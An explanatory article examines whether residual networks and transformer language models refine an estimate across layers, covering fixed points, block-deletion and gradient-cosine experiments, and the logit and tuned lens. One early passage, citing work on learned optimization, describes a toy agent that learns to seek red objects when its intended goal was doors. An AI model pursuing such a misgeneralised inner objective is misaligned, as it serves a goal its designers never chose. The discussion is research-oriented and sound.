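# Iterative refinement across the layers of residual networks, and whether a forward pass can be an optimizing process

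## What a residual network computes, and what it would mean for it to converge

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds a correction to a running state and passes on the sum. In older designs, each layer replaced the state. Many image classifiers are residual networks, and so are the transformers behind current language models. Because each layer adds to the state, many researchers describe such a network as refining an estimate during a forward pass, which is one run of the trained network from input to output. In this view, usually called iterative refinement or iterative inference, early layers produce a rough answer and later layers improve it.

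The idea of iterative refinement comes from numerical mathematics, where applying a rule repeatedly can bring a guess closer to a solution and then keep it there. A trained network may or may not behave this way. To find out, we need terms from machine learning and from dynamical systems theory, which studies rules that determine how a state changes over time.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network maps one list of numbers to another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that takes a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, represented by 30,000 numbers (three per pixel), and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero.

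Training finds the weights. The programmers choose a loss function, which summarizes the network's errors on a set of examples as a single number. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which that number changes with each weight, and a training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, every forward pass uses the same weights.

Training is an optimization process that produces a network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether that network could contain an optimization process of its own. The answer matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, because nobody would have chosen the inner process's objective directly. In one toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where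 every door happens to be red, and the agent may learn to head for red things instead. Hubinger and colleagues did not generally count image classifiers as optimizers, and their definition requires a search over options scored by an internal objective, which is more than convergence. Still, a forward pass that improved a candidate answer step by step would be an obvious place to look for an inner optimization process.

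### The residual update

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the residual block for image networks. A block takes in a vector x and puts out F(x) + x, where F is a small stack of ordinary layers. With h for the running state and l for the position in the stack, the update is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

The subscript on F matters a good deal: every block has its own weights, so every block computes its correction by a different function. Substituting the formula into itself, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote the state after n blocks as the starting state plus all the corrections:

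hₙ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₁) + … + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁).

The terms are not independent, since each block works from the sum so far.

Engineers wanted this form because it made very deep networks trainable. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) recount in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that before it, adding layers beyond a certain point often made a network worse even on its own training data. The plain addition gives the gradient a direct route back through the stack, because the gradient at an early block equals the gradient at the last block plus a term that passes through the weights in between. Kaiming He and colleagues tested how much this route matters with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The ordinary version misclassified 6.61% of the test images. When they halved the carried-over state at every block, training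 failed. When they halved the corrections too, training worked but the error rose to 12.35%. Halving the state at each of the network's 54 blocks leaves almost nothing of the original signal.

The residual formula was meant to make networks trainable, and it does not by itself make them refine anything. A block can use its addition to sharpen an estimate already in the state, or to put something new into coordinates that earlier blocks left alone. Greff and colleagues made the refinement view more precise. On their account, the blocks within a stage, a run of blocks whose states have the same size, all estimate the same features. If the first block detects simple shapes, the rest of the stage works on simple shapes too, and the difference between each block's value for a feature and the feature's final value should average zero over many inputs. The level of description changes only between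 stages, where the size of the state changes. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) compares iterative inference with a rival, the circuit hypothesis, in which separate components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. Both could be true of different parts of one network.

Transformers use the same update with two additions per layer. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one state vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

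hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output),

where the attention sublayer brings in information from other positions and the feed-forward sublayer works on each position alone. At the start the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study of Anthropic's Claude models. At the end the network normalizes the vector, which rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A last function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

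### Layers as time steps

The layer index l can be treated as time. Multiplying the correction by a step size s gives hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + s·Fₗ(hₗ), which is the update rule of the Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The method repeatedly calculates the current rate of change and moves a short way along it. *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families* (2019) makes this correspondence explicit, with the depth of the network as the total running time.

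If the picture is right, a network with more blocks should cover the same stretch of time in smaller steps. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports measurements that fit this prediction, with the average size of a correction falling roughly as one over the number of blocks. This isn't evidence of convergence, because dividing the same stretch of time into more steps makes each step smaller whether or not the network converges.

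When the same rule f is applied at every step, the state may settle at a fixed point, a state p that the rule leaves unchanged, so f(p) = p. For a residual update, the correction is zero at a fixed point. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states that lead to it. Some rules instead lead to a limit cycle, a loop of states that repeats forever. For example, x → 3.2x(1 − x), started almost anywhere between 0 and 1, ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. Other rules never settle. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) contrasts x → x + 1, which grows without limit, with x → (x + 1)/2, which approaches 1 from every start.

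The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is a contraction: it brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor c below 1. Here c is ½. Started at 9, the rule gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5, and the distance to 1 halves each time. The contraction theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, covers every rule of this kind on ordinary space of any dimension. Such a rule has exactly one fixed point p, every starting state leads there, and after t steps

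|xₜ − p| ≤ cᵗ · |x₀ − p|.

The bound follows from the definition because f(p) = p, so each application of f multiplies the distance to p by at most c.

A variant of the bound can be used without knowing p. The remaining distance to p is at most c/(1 − c) times the length of the last step. That multiplier is 1 when c = ½ and 99 when c = 0.99, so small steps late in a network are little evidence that it is close to p unless c is also known.

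### A square root in three layers

An old averaging rule for square roots can serve as a toy residual network. To approximate √2, the rule replaces a positive guess x with the average of x and 2/x. If x is too large, 2/x is too small, and their average is closer to √2 than x. A residual block applies the rule by adding the correction F(x) = 1/x − x/2 to x. Starting from x = 1, three identical blocks produce the following:

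| Block | State in | Correction | State out | Distance of x² from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.08333 | 1.4167 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 1.4167 | −0.00245 | 1.41422 | 0.000006 |

The true value is 1.41421. The rule has two fixed points, √2 and −√2. Every positive guess leads to √2 and every negative guess to −√2, so the rule cannot be a contraction on the whole number line. It is a contraction from √2 upwards, with c = ½, and any positive guess lands in that region after one step. By the theorem, the last two blocks must cut the error at 1.5, about 0.086, to at most 0.021. The actual error is only 0.000002, because the bound covers the worst case and this rule converges faster as it nears √2.

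Another three-block network could add the constants in the correction column (0.5, then −0.08333, then −0.00245) whatever the state. Started at 1, it passes through the same states as the averaging network and gives the same answer, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching the corrections shrink. But if someone changes the state after the first block from 1.5 to 1.6, the averaging network removes nearly all of the error and ends at 1.41425, while the network of constants keeps the full error and ends at 1.51422.

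### Why an ordinary network has no fixed point

Like the network of constants, an ordinary residual network applies a different function at each layer and then stops. A fixed point is defined for a single update rule, which the network does not have. The state after a hundred more steps is also undefined, because the network has no layers left to compute it. Treating the network as a differential equation does not solve this, since the equation's weights also change with time.

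Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, call the ordinary residual network a time-variant system. Giving every block the same weights, known as weight tying, makes it time-invariant, so that it applies one function repeatedly. They found that residual networks with tied weights kept most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the networks used batch normalization, which rescales values by their mean and spread over a batch of examples, and they generally performed worse when all steps shared the same means and spreads. Computing these separately for each step restored performance, but it also made the function differ a little from step to step again.

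Weight tying also creates a problem of its own. In Liao and Poggio's basic design the input sets the starting state and has no further influence. If such a network reached the same end from every start, it would give the same answer to every input. The square-root rule shows the way out. To find √a for any positive a, the rule has to be x → (x + a/x)/2, with a present at every step. If a served only as the first guess and the rule kept its 2, the network would return √2 for every positive input. Feeding the input back in at each step is called input injection. Anil and colleagues argue that both weight tying and input injection are necessary for what they call path independence, where a network reaches the same final behaviour for a given input whatever its starting state. (They set aside networks that ignore their input altogether.)

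With both in place, the strict definition applies again. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) states it for looped language models, transformers that run a block of layers several times before predicting each token. A state z is a fixed point for the input x if F(z; x) = z. Deep equilibrium models define their output as such a point. Looped designs differ in how much of this setup they adopt. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares two families, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, starting from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Huginn repeats a middle block between ordinary first and last layers, and injects the output of the first layers at every repetition.

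### Three questions to ask of a network

*Does the state settle?* When the layers share weights, researchers can run extra steps and check whether the state stops changing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats the state after 128 repetitions as the fixed point and measures how far the state is from it at each earlier repetition. That distance is zero at repetition 128 by definition, so the informative part is how early the curve flattens. In an ordinary network, the nearest substitute is to check whether the corrections shrink from layer to layer, but they also shrink in the network of constants.

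To test whether a network recovers from a disturbance, a researcher can alter the state partway through a run and compare the final state with that of an undisturbed run. Path independence is a stricter requirement, because the network must reach the same final state after any disturbance. A network that fails it may still recover from small disturbances. The averaging rule, for example, returns to √2 if the state is moved to 1.6 but goes to −√2 if it is moved to −1. Recovery also doesn't require a fixed point, since training could teach later layers to correct certain errors even if no two layers compute the same function.

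*Does a quantity stated in advance fall at every step?* For the averaging rule, the distance of x² from 2 does, as the table shows. For a trained network, the loss is a natural candidate. The quantity must be stated in advance because anyone who has already seen a run can find something that fell during it, such as the number of layers remaining.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rule x → 3.2x(1 − x) returns to its loop after a small disturbance but never settles on a single state. When the network of constants starts at 1, every step brings x² closer to 2, but the network cannot recover from a disturbance.

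The internal state can also behave differently from the prediction decoded from it. *Déjà View* (2026) describes a looped transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several images. Over 16 repetitions, its decoded camera positions and surface points got steadily more accurate while the state vector kept getting longer. The vector's direction steadied, and the size of each update relative to the state fell about fivefold. None of this requires a fixed point. If a rule adds the same vector at every step, the state's direction settles and the relative updates shrink, but the state grows forever. In a language model, the normalization before the final readout removes most differences in length, so this growth may barely affect the prediction. Conversely, if two words have almost equal scores, the top prediction can change even after the state has almost stopped changing.

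## Image classifiers: whether residual blocks follow the loss gradient

A puzzling result about deleting blocks prompted the first tests of the refinement view, which were on image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network, arranged in 54 blocks, on the small images of CIFAR-10. They then deleted one block at a time, without retraining, so that the state passed unchanged to the next block. Deleting most blocks hardly changed the accuracy. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image between stages. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, behaved similarly to the 110-layer one.

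Error rose as more blocks were removed. It was around 20% with ten blocks gone, against about 6% for the intact network, and performance fell severely with twenty gone. Swapping random pairs of blocks within stages also raised the error gradually. If each layer built a new level of description out of the one before (edges, then shapes, then objects), removing or swapping blocks should make the network fail.

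### Many short networks, or one estimate

Veit and colleagues explained the result by multiplying out the residual formula. For two blocks,

h₂ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₀ + F₀(h₀)).

In a network with two residual blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. On this account a residual network resembles an ensemble, a set of separate networks whose outputs are averaged, and an ensemble gets worse slowly as it loses members. Veit and colleagues also found that the training gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks a path runs through. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a new network using only 23 random blocks at a time, to match those path lengths, it reached an error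 of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

F₁ is not linear, so its output does not split into one part for h₀ and another for F₀(h₀), and a path is not a separate network that makes its own prediction, as the word "ensemble" suggests. Greff and colleagues objected instead that the ensemble account doesn't explain how a block can work when deletions keep changing the kind of input it gets. They answered that the kind of input doesn't change within a stage, because every block there estimates the same features. After a deletion, the next block receives a rougher estimate of those features.

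In symbols, their condition is

E[a − A] = 0,

where a is a feature's value after some block, A is the value it is heading for, and E is the average over images. In statistical terms, every block is an unbiased estimator of A. Since this holds before and after each block, the correction in between must also average zero. Greff and colleagues checked the condition on a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, using the intermediate states for 5,000 validation images. In the first three of its four stages the average error stayed close to zero, and its spread narrowed from block to block. The last stage, which has only three blocks, did not fit, because its estimates were too low on average. Greff and colleagues put this down to a probable weak link in the architecture. It could also be a stage that does something other than refine.

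Even the three stages that fit are fairly weak evidence. Nobody can observe A, so the natural substitute is the stage's own final output. The spread around that output must reach zero at the last block, and it would narrow along the way even if every block added independent noise, because fewer additions remain. An average of zero doesn't require refinement either. A block that replaced each feature with an unrelated one with the same average would also produce it, and as Greff and colleagues point out, batch normalization may itself keep the average correction near zero.

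They also reproduce a more direct visualization from Chu, Yang and Tadinada, which follows one filter through the three blocks of a network's first stage. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were six bright reflections and three light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections, so the filter still responded to the same kind of feature but had become more selective.

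The deletion results fit a network that refines nothing. The network of constants from the square-root example computes 1 + 0.5 − 0.08333 − 0.00245. Shuffling its blocks changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on order, and deleting its last block changes the result by only 0.00245. Deleting its first block, however, leaves 0.914, whereas the averaging network ends at 1.4167 whichever one of its three blocks is missing, because the remaining two perform the same computation. So if the blocks of a real network were interchangeable refiners, early ones should be about as expendable as late ones.

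### Why training pushes a correction downhill

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the refinement view's unobservable target, A, with the loss, which researchers can measure.

Let L(h) be the loss that would result if the network's final classifier read the state h directly. The weights are fixed here, and the state is what varies. The gradient ∇L(h) has one entry per coordinate of the state: the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate rose. A block moves the state from h to h + F(h), and for a small move the first-order Taylor approximation gives

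L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h).

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The error of the approximation grows with the square of the correction's length, so halving the correction cuts the error to about a quarter. Applying the formula to the last block, then to the one before it, and so on back to block i, gives

L(hₙ) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Fᵢ(hᵢ) · ∇L(hᵢ) + … + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁) · ∇L(hₙ₋₁).

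Training lowers the loss on the left side. One way to do this is to make the dot products on the right negative, so that each correction points at least partly downhill. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore define iterative inference as moving down the loss surface from block to block. But training only has to lower the total, so one block can go uphill if others more than make up for it. Training can also lower L(hᵢ), the loss at the starting point of the sum. When corrections are large, the approximation fails and the argument is weak.

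Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 if the correction points directly opposite the loss gradient, 0 if it is perpendicular to the gradient, and 1 if it points in the same direction.

### What the cosines showed

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this cosine in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and again on CIFAR-100. One was the 110-layer design that Veit and colleagues had damaged, and another was a wide network with twelve blocks. The other two were built for the study. One had ten blocks that all work on states of the same size, and the other had three such runs of blocks, separated by an averaging step that shrinks the image. The average cosine was negative at every block of every network, and generally more so in the later blocks, but it was small. At the last block of the 110-layer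 network it was around −0.1, which is about 84 degrees from the direction of steepest descent.

The measured gradient sometimes differs from the one in the derivation. In the early stages of a multi-stage network, the state is the wrong size for the final classifier, so the gradient must be backpropagated through all the remaining blocks. A negative cosine then means that a small extra step in the direction of the block's correction would lower the loss at the end of the forward pass. For the last stage, Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the classifier directly after each block. The cosines stayed negative throughout training, and accuracy rose gradually from block to block.

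In the two purpose-built networks, the first block's correction was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, while later corrections were relatively small. Deleting the first few blocks, especially the first, ruined these networks' predictions, but deleting most later ones did little. The pattern was milder in the 110-layer and wide networks, which have extra layers between stages that change the state without any residual addition. Jastrzębski and colleagues think these layers build most of the new features. In a network without them, the first blocks have to do so. The damage from deleting a block thus roughly follows the size of its correction, as it does in the network of constants. The late blocks may be refining an estimate, but the small effect of deleting them can't establish this, because removing any small correction disturbs the state only slightly.

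To see which images the late blocks affect, Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at borderline cases, meaning images that would switch between right and wrong if the probability changed by less than 10%. They applied the final classifier after each of the last five blocks of the 110-layer network. Overall accuracy barely changed, but each block corrected a good share of the borderline images that were still wrong after the previous block. The loss on images that were already right got slightly worse. Predictions also became more confident in every group, and on test images the loss rose after the final block.

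Growing confidence suggests a less interesting explanation for the cosines, which is that the blocks may only strengthen whichever class is already ahead. Such a block would lower the loss on every image the network had right and raise it on those it had wrong, and the 110-layer network gets about 94% of test images right. But a block like this could never change an answer, so the corrected borderline images show that the late blocks do at least a little more.

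### Running the last block again

If the last block refines an estimate, applying it more times should refine the estimate further, or at least not make it worse. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded, so they scaled the block's output to keep the state in the region where the network works well. The cosine between the block's output and the loss gradient then stayed negative at every extra step, instead of only the first two. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images in a test set of 10,000.

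This is a poor result for a convergent rule. The state did not settle on its own, and the steps had to be shrunk to keep it from diverging. Staying nearby for twenty small steps is not evidence of a fixed point either. The loss, the only quantity specified in advance, fell on training images but rose on new ones.

Two groups have since repeated the test on language models without changing their weights. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tried repeating each possible run of consecutive layers three times. Every choice lowered the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, and some brought it close to chance. Averaging the repeated states with earlier ones removed the damage and raised the score from 68.75% to 69.53%. That gain is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 1.3 points,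 and they chose which layers to repeat using scores on the same benchmark. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others.

In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the Euler method, treating a run of layers as one step of size 1 along a differential equation. Repeating the run takes the state to time 2, but the later layers were trained on the state at time 1. Taking two half-steps instead is meant to approximate the state at time 1 more accurately. In their tests, full repetition almost always hurt performance, while shorter steps, partly averaged with the normal output, gave small gains. The largest was 2.64 percentage points on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for one 4-billion-parameter model. Even short steps worked only in a narrow band of layers. In a 28-layer model, looping the middle four layers raised scores by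 0.55 points across 16 tasks, while looping all 28 lowered scores by 27.73 points. If the middle layers were bringing the state to rest, continuing to time 2 would be harmless, so the results suggest that the state is still changing when it leaves those layers.

### Sharing one block across many steps

If late blocks all do the same job, they should also be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a 110-layer network in which all blocks from the fifth onward within each stage shared the same weights. It fitted the training images less well than an ordinary 110-layer network, and it did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights. The cause was again explosion. Before training began, repeating the same operation made the activations and gradients grow at each step. Liao and Poggio had reported better results from sharing, but they compared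 their networks with shallower ones.

The fix was to give each step its own batch normalization statistics and learned scales and shifts, and to start the scales at 0.1. The test errors below are averages over four training runs.

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, nothing shared | 0.57 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
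| 146 layers, shared | 0.58 | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, nothing shared | 1.74 | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Sharing makes good use of few weights, but the ordinary 110-layer network is clearly better, so its late blocks were not just copies of one another. More steps of the shared block helped slightly on CIFAR-100 and hurt slightly on CIFAR-10. The separate normalization rules out a strict fixed point, as it did for Liao and Poggio's networks. Later networks trained for extra steps from the start do considerably better.

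### The same measurement on a language model

The Taylor argument is not specific to images. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer open language model, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but its absolute value never exceeded 0.05.

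A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so even the best-aligned updates were within three degrees of perpendicular to the gradient. The squared cosine is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient, which is at most 1/400. "Gradient descent on the state" therefore describes very little of a layer's update. The layers could still be optimizing, because in a long, narrow valley the gradient points mostly across the valley, and the direction to the bottom is almost perpendicular to it.

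Belrose and colleagues argue that 0.05 is still large for vectors of this size. The state for one stretch of text has 8,388,608 coordinates, and only 5% of cosines between random vectors of that size fell below −0.0006, whereas almost all the measured ones did. Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, because they don't favour certain directions as real updates and gradients do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter when comparing the updates of neighbouring layers. A cosine six standard deviations from the mean for random vectors was typically about three from the mean for updates drawn independently from the layers' real outputs. A fairer baseline for Pythia would pair each update with the gradient from a different text.

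Belrose and colleagues also repeated the deletion experiment. Removing the first layer of Pythia did great damage, but removing any other single layer barely raised the loss.

In 2026, Patrawala and colleagues compared layers' updates with each other rather than with the loss gradient. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, they found that each layer's update partly reverses the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart did not oppose each other. The reversal is absent at the start of training and grows during it, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's reversal changed with it. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes some of them. By contrast, earlier work they cite found positive cosines in vision transformers.

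The loss can fall steadily even when one update undoes much of the previous one. Two updates that are each 87 degrees from the direction of steepest descent can be as much as 174 degrees apart, so they can nearly oppose each other while each lowers the loss a little. "Refinement" is therefore a fair word for the small part of each update that lies along the gradient, but it is misleading for the rest.

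The other measurements show no single pattern. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports that in ordinary 12- and 24-layer transformers, the updates of early layers point in similar directions, but the similarity fades with distance and turns negative for the last layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found correlated updates across sixteen language models, but their similarity measure gives the same value if every vector in one set is reversed, so it can't distinguish a layer that continues the previous one's work from a layer that undoes it. They also show that similar states prove little, because each state contains all the earlier updates, so neighbouring states look alike whatever the layers compute. For a 32-layer model whose updates were equally large and all perpendicular to each other, their measure of how many distinguishable states the model passes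 through would be only 1.94.

### How much follows from arithmetic

Part of the alignment result was almost inevitable. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, and the trained 110-layer network has a final loss near 0.001 on its training images. If the loss computed from the state falls from the first figure to the second in small steps, then by the Taylor formula the dot products must add up to about −2.3. Their average must therefore be negative, whatever mechanism produces the steps.

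The network of constants also shows that alignment with the gradient is no evidence that a network recovers from a disturbance. The loss here is the squared distance of x² from 2. When the network starts at 1, the cosine is exactly −1 at all three blocks, which is perfect alignment. The later cosines are still −1 after x is disturbed from 1.5 to 1.6, so the corrections point the right way. But the network cannot undo the disturbance, because the size of its corrections doesn't depend on how far x is from the target.

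It is also difficult to call a block a gradient step because the gradient depends on the correct label, which is not an input to the network. Suppose a thousand images reach a block in exactly the same state, and 700 show cats and 300 show dogs. The block adds the same vector to all of them. If the classifier would give "cat" 70% and "dog" 30% at that state, the gradients of the thousand images cancel out, and to first order no correction can lower their average loss. If it would give each 50%, a push towards "cat" lowers the loss for 700 images and raises it for 300, and the average loss falls. So a block can lower the average loss only where the state holds information about the label that the final classifier does not yet use correctly. The block learns an estimate of the average gradient for states like this one. The actual gradients were computed during training, and no part of the forward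 pass needs to calculate a loss.

The arithmetic leaves open where along the network the improvement happens. In the trained classifiers it happens gradually across the last stage, where the accuracy of the directly attached classifier rises block by block and the cosines are negative throughout. A residual network could instead do all its useful work in coordinates that the classifier ignores and convert the result in its final block. Its final loss would be just as low, but the loss read from its state would stay flat until that block. Training spread the conversion over many small corrections, even though the training loss depended only on the final output.

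## Language models: how the next-token prediction changes from layer to layer

A transformer's residual stream keeps the same size throughout, so the output layer can turn the state after any layer into a prediction. Since 2020, researchers have used this to follow the predicted next token through a forward pass. Seeing where the prediction improves is harder in a multi-stage image classifier, because its early states are the wrong size for the final readout.

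### The logit lens

A language model with n layers computes its scores for the next token, called logits, as

logits = W · Norm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) + … + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁)).

Here hₗ is the state that enters layer l, Norm is the final normalization, and W is the output matrix. Setting all the remaining corrections to zero gives the logit lens:

LogitLens(hₗ) = W · Norm(hₗ).

Decoding the state after an intermediate layer gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers, a state of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and layers after that gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the intermediate guess was "oreceptor",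 which later changed to the correct "oregressive". In most cases, the final prediction already ranked high by the middle layers.

Some predictions formed much later. One test text mentioned two senses of the word "plasma" and ended just before the word would appear again in a repeated phrase. GPT-2 predicted "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low until the last few layers, even though simply continuing the repetition would have produced it.

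The post also overstated how quickly GPT-2 discards its input. It suggested that this happens at once, because after a single layer the decoded distribution was already more like the final output than like the input token. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another and is zero when the two are identical. The KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison, and when measured from the input instead, as two commenters proposed, the jump was far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, and the first "plasma" remained strikingly well preserved.

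The lens would show gibberish for a network that rotated its state at every layer and undid the rotations at the end, even though the network's outputs would be exactly the same. nostalgebraist's explanation for why the lens works is that residual layers leave the state's coordinates alone unless training pushes them to change, and that weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours small changes. In the simplest case, one weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while 48 weights of 1/48 produce the same total change with a combined penalty of 1/48. Weight decay may also partly explain why trained image classifiers spread their improvement over many blocks.

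### Bias and drift

The logit lens did much worse on some other models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

Even readable guesses can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of every vocabulary item over a large body of text, once using the lens at a given layer and once using the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave tokens, on average, between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their final probability (a geometric mean weighted by the final probabilities). By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model they compared, with 160 million weights,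 differed from those of the 12-billion-weight model by only 0.0068 bits.

Bias in the lens makes it hard to interpret the successive predictions as an improving estimate. If the lens gives the word "the" too low a probability at layer 10 on every text, a later rise in that probability is not evidence that the model's prediction has improved. Greff and colleagues likewise required that a feature's error average zero in image networks.

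Part of the bias comes from setting the remaining corrections to zero. If their average is far from zero, the model can rely on it as a constant, which the lens leaves out. The other problem is representational drift, where the same feature takes a different form at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of the state vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns were less alike in layers that were further apart. A few coordinates with enormous variance also appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison unless they are removed.

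### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues addressed both problems by fitting a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The vector bₗ stands in for the missing average, and the matrix Aₗ translates the state into the coordinates that the output layer expects. The model's weights stay frozen. Training starts from the identity map and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Training uses this target instead of the true next token because a probe trained on the true token might learn things about text that the model itself had not learned.

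The quality measure was perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell from layer to layer. The bias also largely disappeared. A map fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, and the loss was smaller where the states' patterns of variation were more similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Neighbouring layers therefore use similar coordinates, which would be necessary if each layer adjusted the previous layer's estimate.

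### Whether the probe makes the path look smooth

Training fits each of these maps to the same final output, so a smooth approach to that output might be an artifact of the probe. At the last layer, a map that changes nothing reproduces the output exactly. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the current token, so even the best map can only predict what usually follows that token. Perplexity therefore has to fall somewhere between the first layer and the last.

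The decoded predictions could improve gradually from layer to layer even if the model never held an intermediate prediction. Suppose one layer encodes that the text is in French, a later layer encodes that a noun comes next, and a layer near the end determines the word. The earlier layers contain no candidate words. Yet the fitted map would decode the first state as a distribution over common French words and the second as a distribution over French nouns, which would look like steady refinement.

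The same doubt applies to a more recent result. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models and described them as guessing first and refining later. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. But a lens that received no information about the text would also predict frequent tokens, because it would return its constant term, which is fitted to the model's average output. Gupta and colleagues argue, partly from ablations of the lens, that their result reflects the information in early layers. This may well be right, but the lens could predict frequent tokens because an early layer lacks information, without that layer having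 made a guess.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the state whose replacement by an average value most changed the lens's prediction, then made the same replacements in the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's final output. These changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

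These checks are good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on irrelevant features. They don't rule out the French example, because erasing "this is French" would change the lens's prediction and the model's final output in much the same way.

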